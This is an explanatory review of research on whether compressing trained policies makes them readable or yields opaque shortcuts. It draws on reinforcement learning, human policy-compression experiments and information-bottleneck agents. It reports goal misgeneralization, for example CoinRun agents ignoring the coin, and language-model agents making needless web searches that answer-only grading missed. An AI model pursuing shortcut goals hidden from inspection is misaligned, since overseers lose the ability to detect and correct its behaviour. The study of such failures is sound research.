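# Does compression make trained AI policies easier to interpret, or does it produce opaque shortcuts?

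## What do "compressed", "interpretable" and "shortcut" mean for a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes this setup in the usual formal way, as a set of states, a set of actions, and functions for the probability of each next state and for the reward.

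In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network, made of simple units (neurons) joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Nobody can read a list of a million weights and tell what the agent will do in a room it has never entered.

One idea for making a policy easier to understand is to make it smaller. Compression pressure is any limit or penalty, during training or afterwards, that makes a policy use less of some resource. Engineers often apply it for other reasons, such as speed and cost. People work under a comparable limit, and *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* models them as having a fixed capacity for how closely their actions can depend on the situation. Whether a person can understand a smaller policy remains an open question, partly because researchers use the key words differently.

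### One agent and two doors

Suppose an agent holding a key stands in front of two doors. The key and the doors each carry one of ten symbols, and exactly one door matches the key. Opening the matching door earns a reward of 1, and opening the other earns 0. There are 180 possible situations (10 key symbols × 9 symbols for the wrong door × 2 door arrangements). By mistake, the designers put the matching door on the left 95 percent of the time in the training rooms.

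Three different policies do well in those rooms. A memorised table lists each situation from training and the door that worked in it. The matching rule opens the door whose symbol equals the key's. "Go left" ignores the key and the symbols.

The table is correct for every situation it contains, but it has no entry for an eleventh symbol, which the matching rule would handle correctly. "Go left" earns an average of 0.95 per room in training. It earns 0.5 per room in a building where the matching doors are evenly divided between left and right, and nothing where they are all on the right.

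*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports almost exactly this failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin.

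### How much does a policy use?

One way to measure a policy is by how much its actions depend on the state. Mutual information expresses this in bits: it is the amount that someone who sees only the action learns, on average, about the state. For a policy, *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* gives the formula

$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a|s)}{P(a)}$$

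where P(s) is how often state s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that state, and P(a) is how often the action occurs across all states. This quantity is the policy complexity.

"Go left" takes the same action everywhere, so π(a|s) equals P(a), the logarithm is zero, and the policy complexity is 0 bits. The matching rule goes left in 95 percent of the training rooms and right in 5 percent, so its policy complexity is about 0.29 bits. If it went left and right equally often, the complexity would be 1 bit. A table that covers all 180 situations gives the same actions as the matching rule and has the same policy complexity, so a penalty on policy complexity does not distinguish a memorised list from a general rule.

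Description length is the number of bits needed to write a policy down in a given language. Grünwald illustrates the idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but the shortest program that prints a record of coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself. For the doors, the full table needs 180 one-bit entries, provided that writer and reader have agreed on the order of the situations, while the matching rule takes one line. A decision tree is a chart of questions with an action at the end of each branch, and "go left" needs no questions. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes via Decision-Tree Learning* (2024) notes that a policy with the same action in every state is a single leaf.

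Designers can put a ceiling or a price on at least five resources:

- the information that some stage of a model passes on about the input (such a stage is an information bottleneck)
- the number of neurons
- the number of connections, which designers limit by forcing most weights to exactly zero (weight sparsity)
- the size of the policy, when it takes the form of a decision tree or a program
- the words that a language model writes as reasoning before its answer, known as its chain of thought; the usual tool is a length penalty, a deduction from reward that grows with the length of the text.

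These limits restrict different policies, though "go left" is about as simple as a policy can be under any of them. A cap on program size excludes the full table long before it excludes the matching rule, while a penalty on policy complexity affects both equally.

### Intended rule or shortcut, readable or opaque

Whether a policy follows the intended rule and whether a person can read it are separate questions, because a policy can meet either condition without the other. Discussions of compression often conflate them.

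A shortcut is a decision rule that earns reward in training by relying on a cue that isn't part of the intended task, and that fails when the cue no longer predicts the right action. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved. Ordinary tests use new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they detect memorisation, which fails on those examples, but miss shortcuts.

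What counts as a shortcut depends on what the designer wanted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of land birds and water birds. A model that relies on the background is taking a shortcut if the task is to recognise birds, but not if the task is to classify by habitat. Likewise, "go left" would be correct if the builder had meant the left door, and examining the policy can't show what the builder meant.

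Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, formally define the distinction for robots that follow instructions in words. The intended policy depends on the instruction and the visual details needed to carry it out. The shortcut policy uses the same details but replaces the instruction with an irrelevant cue that accompanied it in training, such as the camera's viewpoint. To test which policy a robot has learned, they pair the instruction for one task with the viewpoint from another and see which task it attempts.

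A shortcut does not always harm the final result. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, where web search helps, and on mathematics problems, where it does not. In one run they put a meaningless source tag on every factual question. Afterwards the agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of a set of simpler mathematics problems when the tag was present and on 0.9 percent when it was absent. Its accuracy hardly differed, at 83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without it, so anyone grading only the answers would have missed the unnecessary searches.

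A policy is interpretable if inspecting it lets a person correctly predict what it will do in new situations, and opaque if it does not. This is close to what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton observed that a large model can still take little work to use for one decision, as when each decision in a large tree follows a single branch. He also warned that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. Defining it by prediction at least lets us measure it. We can show people the policy, then some new rooms, and record how often they correctly name the door that the agent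 will open.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations.

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | A one-line program that opens the door whose symbol equals the key's | A network that finds the matching door every time, through a computation that nobody can trace in its weights |
| Shortcut | A decision tree with one leaf: left | A network that heads left whatever the key, though its activity varies with the symbols and looks like matching |

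The memorised table fits awkwardly. Anyone can look up a row, but no row covers a new symbol.

Both kinds of shortcut have turned up in the video game Pong. The game's programmers made the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that ordinary deep networks had learned to do this. The networks scored well, and maps of which parts of the screen influenced their choices looked sensible, but the agents could not catch the ball when the researchers hid the opponent. The same team built agents that work through named concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and choose actions with a decision tree. In these agents, a person could see the reliance on the opponent's paddle and remove it.

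*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a similar case in a small grid world with lava and a goal square. A decision-tree policy solved the training level consistently, but reading the tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, and nothing about the goal. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Neural policies failed in the same way, but they had no tree that someone could have read to predict the failure.

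A readable shortcut is therefore useful, in a sense. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) stress in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models do not necessarily create trust and may give people reason to distrust them. Distrust is the right response to a rule like "go left". An opaque shortcut is more dangerous because it works in training and inspection does not reveal it.

### The hopeful hypothesis and the worried one

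The hopeful hypothesis is that compression pushes policies towards the readable rule. A small policy has fewer parts to inspect. It also has no room to memorise cases, so it has to rely on whatever regularity the task contains.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, saw something like this in small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30 percent of all pairs and first memorised them, then began to get the unseen pairs right after around 10,000 passes through the data. Training included weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, and the change did not occur without such a penalty. A general mechanism had formed gradually before this improvement, and weight decay then removed the memorised parts. These networks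 are not agents, but the hopeful hypothesis predicts the same sequence. Work on limiting connections also supports the hypothesis. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for simple tasks, meaning the small sets of components and connections that carry out one behaviour, are roughly 16 times smaller in sparse language models than in dense ones of comparable quality.

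If compression produces opaque shortcuts, the hypothesis is that a small policy drops computations that need a lot of capacity and packs the rest densely. Comparing symbols uses some capacity, whereas going left uses none and gives up only 5 percent of the reward. A network short of neurons can also store several features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, so that each neuron responds to more features and is harder to interpret.

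A compressed policy can be a shortcut without being opaque. With enough compression, the door agent's policy becomes "go left", which is a bad policy but the easiest to read. Dense packing seems more likely to make a policy hard to interpret under moderate compression, when the policy still has a lot to do with little capacity.

### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and the reader may not know that language. For example, the matching rule takes nineteen questions when written in the obvious way as a decision tree where each question concerns one symbol on one object ("is the key a circle?", "is the left door a circle?"). In a language that has a test for sameness, the rule takes one question and produces identical behaviour.

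Grünwald explains why theory gives limited help. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given string differ by at most a constant, however long the string. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones it can outweigh everything else, and the ranking of candidates may then depend on arbitrary details of syntax. The door policies are very short, so Kohler and colleagues translate all their policies into the same plain style of Python before comparing sizes.

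Descriptions in a common language can be compared by length, but a reader may not understand that language. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) relays an argument by Zhou and Danks that a model is interpretable only for a specific audience, and that engineers, users and affected people each need something different. In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore start from the known result that a message sent with optimal efficiency looks like random noise to a receiver who does not know its language. Any pattern the receiver could spot would be a redundancy that a better code would have removed. Trained networks are presumably far from optimal codes, so they need not look like noise, but the result shows that removing redundancy can also remove the patterns an unfamiliar reader would use to start interpreting them.

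*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) examines a small network that had learned to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had broken such networks' internal representation of numbers into waves of different frequencies, much as one analyses a sound. They found every frequency in use and saw no simple structure. Each number from 1 to 112 is some power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents, so Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent. Only four frequencies then stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer each responded almost entirely to a single frequency. No neuron did so when the same weights were analysed with the numbers in their ordinary order.

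## How does limited working memory shape what people learn?

Working memory keeps information in mind while a person uses it, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Most people can hold only a few items in working memory at once, so someone learning a new task is also under a kind of compression pressure. Psychologists have measured how that pressure changes people's choices.

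The best-supported finding is that people fall back on their most frequent actions when they are short of working memory. There is less evidence, much of it theoretical, that the same shortage pushes them to find rules and groupings.

### The theory of policy compression

Policy compression treats a person as an agent that maximises reward while its policy complexity, I(S;A), stays at or below a capacity C:

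$$\max_\pi \sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(S;A)\le C$$

Here Q(s,a) is the reward that action a earns on average in state s, so the double sum is the average reward of the whole policy. The policy that solves this problem has the form

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\exp\left[\beta Q(s,a)+\log P^*(a)\right]$$

The sign ∝ means that the values of the right-hand side are rescaled to add up to 1 across all actions. The logarithm is natural. The term βQ(s,a) favours the action that earns the most reward in the current state, while log P\*(a) favours actions that the policy takes often across all states. β sets the balance between the two terms. An agent with plenty of capacity has a large β, so it chooses mainly by reward. As capacity shrinks, β shrinks too, and action frequency comes to dominate the choice. The inverse, 1/β, is the extra reward per unit of information that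 the agent would gain from slightly more capacity.

P\*(a) is the average of π\*(a|s) over the states, so each depends on the other. The usual way to solve for both is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess at the policy, calculates how often it takes each action, updates the policy from those frequencies and repeats until the policy stops changing. Shuze Liu and Samuel Gershman point out in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* that this distinguishes policy compression from methods that penalise an agent for departing from a fixed default. In policy compression, the default comes from the agent's own behaviour, so it adapts to the task.

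Without the log P\*(a) term, the formula becomes the softmax rule, a standard model of choice in reinforcement learning. A softmax agent with a small β also makes many mistakes, but it spreads them evenly over equally bad actions, whereas an agent that compresses its policy errs toward the actions it usually takes.

### Three pictures and three keys

Suppose a screen shows one of three equally likely pictures and a person presses one of three keys. Key A earns a point for pictures 1 and 2, key B earns a point for picture 3, and key C never earns anything. The correct policy presses A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time, so its complexity is

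$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3\approx 0.92\ \text{bits}$$

Identifying the picture exactly would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The policy needs less because it doesn't have to distinguish picture 1 from picture 2. Solving the equations for tighter limits gives the following policies.

| Capacity (bits) | Average reward | Presses A for pictures 1 and 2 | Presses A for picture 3 |
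|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 96% | 21% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 93% | 47% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |

Halving the information reduces the reward by only a tenth, and most of the loss comes from picture 3. The compressed policy never presses C. A softmax agent with the same β as in the second row (about 2.2) would press A and C 9 percent of the time each for picture 3.

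The last row is a habit, like the door agent's "go left" policy. It earns two thirds of the possible reward whatever is on the screen, but it would fail if picture 3 became common. Both this habit and the full policy in the first row are perfectly predictable, while the policies between them are harder to predict. At 0.20 bits, the response to picture 3 is close to a coin toss, so even knowing the policy exactly would not help anyone guess the next key. In this example, moderate compression makes single choices less predictable than either extreme does, but through randomness rather than a hidden computation.

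### Do people behave this way?

Lucy Lai and Gershman tested these predictions directly in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024). They recruited 200 people online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Everyone did three tasks, each with a control block and a test block. The researchers matched the two blocks for average and maximum available reward so that a difference in motivation could not explain the results.

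One task changed how often three pictures appeared, showing one on 60 percent of test-block trials and the other two on 20 percent each. People earned more reward than in the control block, with policies of about the same complexity. When they made a mistake on a rare picture, they tended to press the key that was right for the common one, even though the other wrong key gave the same reward. The bias was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one rare picture and 0.15 for the other.

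In the test block of another task, two of the pictures had two keys that always gave a reward, and one of those keys also worked for the third picture. People preferred the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation, even though either key would have earned the same reward. They also earned more in this block with less complex policies. This is the study's most favourable result for compression, since people gave up information about the pictures without losing reward.

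The remaining task was structured like the worked example, with one key correct for two of the three pictures. When the researchers cut the time allowed from two seconds to one, policy complexity and reward each fell by about half a standard deviation. People more often pressed the key that was correct for two pictures when they saw the third, but a comparable mistake on the other two pictures became no more frequent.

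Lai and Gershman studied memory load by reanalysing an earlier experiment in which 40 people had to learn different numbers of pictures at once. The bias towards common keys appeared at every load and grew slightly with the number of pictures, though not linearly and perhaps not at every step. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on time pressure because the earlier experiment was not designed to test the effect of memory load on this bias.

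The researchers compared their model with two others that don't penalize complexity. One was the softmax learner. The other combined reinforcement learning with a separate working-memory store. Psychologists had already used this second model successfully to explain how memory load slows learning. Both models could match people's average policy complexity when tuned to do so, but neither produced the preference for common keys. Both also predicted that people with more complex policies would respond faster, but those people responded more slowly in all three tasks.

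This is good evidence that some kind of complexity penalty affects people's policies, but it doesn't settle which kind, because several versions of the compression model fitted almost equally well. Most participants also earned less than the best possible reward for the complexity of their policies, so they had other sources of error. People who used complex policies in one task tended to do so in the others (correlations from 0.43 to 0.57), which could reflect a stable capacity or how hard each person chose to try.

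Perseveration is the tendency to repeat an action regardless of the situation. Under policy compression, it is part of the best policy available to an agent with little capacity, though psychologists have often treated it as a defect. In the redundancy task, participants with simpler policies gained more reward the more strongly they favoured the shared key, while those with complex policies showed no such relation.

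### Larger choices and the price of attention

Three keys are few enough for anyone to consider them all. The experiment by Liu and Gershman used six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had its own number key, which earned 1 point for that picture and lost 0.18 points for any other. The seventh, a "safety" key, always earned 0.2 points. Pressing the same number key throughout would earn less than 0.02 points per trial on average, so someone who ignored the pictures would do best with the safety key. The full policy needs log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.58.

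The researchers analysed data from 75 people who responded under deadlines of 2 seconds, 1 second and half a second. With shorter deadlines, people used simpler policies, pressed fewer different keys and turned to the safety key more often. They knew the right answers in principle, because the researchers had shown them the correct key for every picture before the training and again before the first test. People can therefore compress a policy when they act, and not only because they failed to learn it.

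Thirteen of the 75 participants did worse than they would have by always pressing the safety key. Their policies had low complexity, yet they used six or seven different keys. Liu and Gershman suspect that these people remembered poorly which keys gave rewards, and simulations with noisy reward estimates produced similar results. Low policy complexity can therefore come from either a sensible habit or confusion, and the number of bits alone is not enough to distinguish them.

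The same work includes simulations of a larger problem with 16 states and 32 actions, where an agent can consider only a few actions at a time. Agents with simple policies did better when they considered actions that were good on average across states than when they considered random ones. The benefit disappeared when the agents used a statistical method to correct for the bias in which actions they considered. Earlier studies found that people asked to come up with options tend to think first of generally good ones, and the simulations suggest why that could be efficient.

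*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) tested whether people trade off the complexity of their policies against reward and time, rather than always using as much complexity as a fixed capacity limit allows. Four experiments with 468 people varied the pause between trials, the number of pictures to learn and the size of the reward. With a longer pause, a slow response wastes a smaller share of the session. People used more complex policies when the pause was longer, when there were more pictures and when the reward rose from 0.025 to 2.5 cents. These changes would not occur if people always reached a fixed limit.

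Even after allowing for the value of time, people's policies were simpler than the ones that would have earned the most. The researchers fitted three models to explain the gap: one with no further penalty, one with a penalty proportional to policy complexity, and one that added a squared term, so that each further bit was penalised more than the last. The squared version fitted best in all four experiments. However, the researchers had not planned this modelling in advance, and for the low-reward condition they had to assume that people also valued being correct for its own sake. The exact shape of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but it could plausibly explain why a hard memory limit is difficult to find, since people may stop adding complexity before they reach it.

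*Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (2026) supports the same conclusion for planning. Models that included policy compression best explained how people planned under three kinds of randomness, and the fitted β fell as the environment became more random. People seem to put less effort into tailoring their actions when comparing options carefully is less likely to help.

### Rules, chunks and shorter descriptions

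Policy compression explains why people would ignore a distinction, but not why they would replace a list with a rule. The door agent's memorised table and its matching rule, for example, have the same policy complexity. If memory limits also favour rules, it must be because rules reduce something other than policy complexity, and the obvious candidate is description length.

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, tested how limited working memory affects the part of learning in which a person recognises success. Participants learned which key to press for each of six pictures. Their feedback was an abstract image that counted as a goal or a non-goal, rather than points. In the first experiment, with 54 people, learning got worse as the number of goal images rose from one to four. Only one pair of images mattered on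 any trial, so the burden came from keeping track of the whole set, although confusion between the images could have produced the same result.

A second experiment, with 51 people, therefore kept the number of images fixed at eight and changed only how they were grouped. The images varied in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In others, all three features mattered, as when the goals were a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Although nobody had told them to look for a rule, people chose the right key more often in the one-feature blocks, by 3 to 13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval).

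This is experimental evidence that people benefit when they can shorten what they have to remember. The proposed mechanism, in which a short rule moves into long-term memory and frees working memory for the rest of the task, is still a conceptual model. Participants compressed a definition of success rather than the policy that led to it.

The length of the difficult grouping's description depends on the language used to describe it. Each of its four goals has an odd number of the properties "filled", "orange" and "diamond", and none of the non-goals does. A short program could use that rule, but the participants evidently found it difficult. A memory limit favours rules that are short when expressed in concepts a person already has.

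Chunking is another way to save memory. A chunk is a group of items that a person stores and recalls as one, and people remember sequences far better once they have grouped them. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) made such groups visible by asking people to write programs for a robot that had to walk around a grid and switch on lights. Participants could store a series of instructions as a subroutine and reuse it. In one puzzle, the robot needed 18 actions, but a program that stored "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" and called it three times needed only 13 instructions.

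People favoured short programs and short routes, as a description-length account would predict, but they also reused subroutines more than either preference could explain. A model in which each use of a subroutine makes the next more likely described their behaviour better. This looks much like the log P\*(a) term, with subroutines in place of key presses, because people come to favour the pieces they have already used, even in plans they write out deliberately.

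The remaining arguments for abstraction are mathematical or rest on simulations. *Compression-Driven Abstraction Under Limited Inference* models a learner that chooses between rules, chunks and symmetries by minimising description length, which is the bits needed to state the pattern plus the bits needed to record the experience once the pattern is known. The model also penalises the search itself. This produces thresholds at which the shortest description changes. Suppose that remembering each door situation takes one bit and stating the matching rule takes 40. The list is shorter for the first 39 situations and the rule is shorter after the fortieth, so a learner that always keeps the shorter description switches suddenly. This resembles the abrupt insights people sometimes have. However, a learner that can search only a little examines few candidate patterns and may never consider the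 right one. The researchers tested these ideas in simulations and on language models, so they have yet to show that people switch for this reason.

In *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, Aenugu (2026) makes a related argument about search. Looking through N concepts one by one takes a number of steps proportional to N, written O(N). If a person can compare only C items at a time, the concepts can be sorted into groups of C, and those groups into larger groups of C, for about log_C N levels. The search then takes O(C log_C N) steps. With 256 concepts and groups of four, there are four levels with four comparisons each, so 16 comparisons replace up to 256. Groups of 16 would need 32 comparisons, so a small group size doesn't slow the search.

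The calculation assumes that someone has already built the hierarchy and that the label on each group shows whether the target is inside. An agent with a large memory could use the same hierarchy, so the memory limit gives an agent a reason to build one but not the ability. Aenugu's other support comes from the history of mathematics. John Napier, for instance, complained about the tedium of long multiplications when he introduced logarithms, which turn them into additions. Such cases illustrate the idea but can't show how often a memory limit leads people to a discovery rather than making them give up.

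### What a compressed representation costs

Whatever a learner discards may matter later. *The geometry of efficient codes* (2025) describes the general pattern: a system with limited capacity encodes common and useful things accurately and devotes less capacity to rare or unimportant ones. Picture 3 lost accuracy this way in the worked example. This strategy is sensible as long as the same things stay common and useful.

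In *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, Whitefield and Summerfield (2025) trained people and artificial neural networks on a task in which one feature mattered, then switched to a different kind of feature. Longer initial training made both people and networks less flexible after the switch. The researchers could examine the networks' internal activity, and they found that greater compression made the representation harder to reorganise. Adding a training goal that made the networks reconstruct their input preserved more detail and reduced this inflexibility. Compression may also explain the results in people, but the evidence is less direct because the human experiment varied the length of training, not compression itself.

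Shared structure can also hurt performance. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues found that people trained on tasks with similar structures performed worse than people trained on dissimilar ones. One would expect the reverse, because people could reuse what they had learned when several tasks have the same simple underlying form.

Limited working memory produces both useful rules and stereotyped habits. Which one a person learns appears to depend on the task. If a short rule covers every case and uses concepts the person already has, it saves memory without reducing reward. If the exceptions are rare or time is short, it is more efficient to ignore them and do the usual thing.

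### Where the comparison with trained networks is weak

Nobody is sure what limits human working memory. It could be a shortage of storage (a hard limit) or the difficulty of learning to manage what is stored (a soft limit). To separate the two, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed the hard limit by giving the transformer full access to everything it had seen, and varied only how many symbols it had to keep track of at once. The task still became harder to learn as that number rose.

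They suggest that human limits may have arisen from a similar learning bottleneck. The transformer shows only that this could have happened in people. If they are right, removing neurons from a network imitates human memory limits rather poorly, because much of the human difficulty would remain even in a network with spare capacity. Penalizing an artificial agent for the information it uses is closer to the constraint in the policy compression experiments.

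People who learn under a memory limit use concepts that they largely share with whoever is trying to understand them. When a participant learns that "goals are filled in", the experimenter can understand the rule immediately, because both see shapes, colours and filled areas. A network doesn't start with these shared concepts, so what it learns can be compact and still hard to read. The multiplication network that Nguyen studied had found a compact representation, but the representation looked like a jumble until someone sorted the numbers by exponent.

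People can also put some of their rules into words, and can learn rules from others in the same way. Correa and colleagues' participants wrote their plans in plain instructions such as "walk" and "turn right", and Liu and Gershman could show their participants the right keys. The key-pressing experiments recorded choices and response times but did not ask people to explain their policies. They give good evidence that people rely on common actions when capacity is limited, but they did not measure how many people know they are doing so.

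## What do agents learn when they are charged for the information they use?

Engineers can split an agent's network in two and penalize the agent for the information that passes between the halves. Agents trained this way use fewer bits, and in many experiments they cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Researchers have hardly tested whether a person can understand what these agents have learned.

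### How the charge works

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical design. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the state s into a list of numbers called the code, z. The second half chooses an action from the code alone. The encoder adds noise by calculating a mean and a spread for each number in the code, then drawing the number at random from the bell curve they define. This makes two states hard to tell apart if their curves overlap, whereas an encoder without noise could store any amount of detail in the decimal places.

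Ideally, training would limit the mutual information between states and codes directly. That requires the overall distribution of codes across every state the agent might meet, which is impractical to calculate in most tasks. Designers therefore choose a fixed reference distribution, q(z), usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They charge the agent for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between this reference and the distribution of the code in each state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. Training then maximises

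$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z|s)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\right]$$

where R is the total reward and β is the price of information. A large β means strong compression here, whereas in the policy-compression formula it meant the opposite.

For a code of one number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the matching door is on the left in half of the door agent's rooms. The agent's encoder sends a number with a mean of +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and a standard deviation of 0.5. The charge is about 1.18 bits, and the noise makes the agent open the wrong door about 2 percent of the time. If the encoder always uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the charge is zero, but the second half of the agent receives no information about the room and can only follow a habit such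 as "go left".

A large penalty on information at the start of training can stop an agent from learning anything, because it outweighs the early rewards. Lu and colleagues therefore begin with a noiseless encoder and no penalty, then gradually raise the penalty's weight, β. The agent first learns to do the task and then learns which details it can do without.

### What the charge counts

In the door example, the code carries about 0.91 bits about which door is right, so the penalty includes 0.27 bits that the agent does not use. *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2019) gives the identity that explains the difference. The average KL penalty equals the mutual information plus a term for how far the overall distribution of codes is from the reference distribution. The penalty is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information, and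 an agent can sometimes lower the penalty by rearranging its codes without discarding any information.

The charge also limits policy complexity. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) sets out the data-processing inequality, a standard result that further processing can't add information about the original input. An agent's actions therefore carry no more information about the state than its code does.

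However, the penalty applies only to the information passed between the two halves of the network, not to the computation within them. An encoder with a million weights can carry out an elaborate calculation and pass on one bit. As with policy complexity, the penalty is no larger for a full memorised table than for a rule that gives the same outputs. Mutual information also stays the same if the encoder scrambles its codes in any reversible way, so the penalty doesn't favour an arrangement that a person could follow. It is also no larger for a bit about an irrelevant cue than for a bit about the task.

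### Bottlenecks and generalisation

Most researchers who added information bottlenecks to agents wanted better generalisation. Early in training, an agent sees only states near its starting point, and with so little data it can mistake coincidences for patterns. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) tested whether penalising an agent for the information it uses helps it ignore these coincidences.

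The first experiment used an artificial classification problem in which two signals revealed the right answer. One signal worked in both the training and test data, while the other worked only in training and took a number of forms that the researchers varied. Every model fitted the training data perfectly, so performance on the test data showed which signal each model relied on. Models with a bottleneck relied more on the general signal than models with other common safeguards against overfitting, particularly when there were few training examples.

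This is fairly direct evidence that a bottleneck can steer learning away from a misleading signal. But the misleading signal here was the more complicated of the two. "Go left" is simpler than the matching rule, so in that case a penalty on information pushes the agent towards the shortcut.

Igl and colleagues then trained agents to cross one, two or three rooms joined by doors, with a new layout every time. Their bottleneck agent reached the goal in 43 percent of two-room layouts and 21 percent of three-room layouts. The other fully trained agents solved fewer than 3 percent of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. Part of the improvement came from switching the noise off while the agent collected experience, because random errors could end an attempt before the agent reached any reward.

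After training on 500 levels of CoinRun, the same combination beat the previous best result on new levels. If the new levels kept the coin at the right-hand end, as the standard game does, the test could not have detected the shortcut that Langosco and colleagues found. Igl and colleagues warn that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data change, but they think it should usually help because most environments keep the same underlying mechanics, such as the laws of physics.

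Lu and colleagues changed the physics between training and testing. In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They trained agents with pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and push forces from 7 to 13, then tested them with lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and forces from 1 to 40. The ordinary agent failed at unfamiliar pole lengths, while the one with an information bottleneck handled almost every combination of length and force. It also scored above 195 out of 200 with poles up to 6.8 long and forces of 80 and 160. With a simulated humanoid, a well-chosen penalty on information use raised the average reward under unfamiliar masses and joint damping by around 30 percent.

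The benefit depended on the size of the penalty, though. As β rose in CartPole, the agent succeeded in more of the 20 unfamiliar test conditions, but its performance dropped sharply once the encoder discarded information the agent needed. In a maze experiment, a weak penalty had almost no benefit, while a stronger one let agents master a new maze about twice as fast.

### Robust Predictable Control

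These bottlenecks penalize the agent separately for the information it uses from each observation, even when it could have predicted that observation. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalizes the agent only for information it failed to predict.

Imagine an agent on a circular track of eight squares that needs to know which square it is on. Identifying one square out of eight takes 3 bits, so an ordinary bottleneck charges 33 bits for eleven looks. Suppose the agent is instead charged only for information it could not predict. If every step reliably moves it forward one square, the first look makes all the others predictable and the total falls to 3 bits. If the track is slippery and each step works only half the time, each later look adds 1 bit and the total is 13. An agent that can choose between the tracks then has a reason to take the reliable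 one, even if both lead to the same reward.

The method puts this into the reward at each step:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\lambda\left[\log m(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)-\log\phi(z_{t+1}|s_{t+1})\right]$$

The encoder φ produces the next code from the next state, while the model m predicts that code from only the current code and action. If the prediction is as good as the observation, the two terms cancel and the penalty is zero. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to paying for an observation and getting a refund on the bits the model had predicted. The penalty per bit, λ, rises automatically when the agent exceeds its information budget and falls when it is under.

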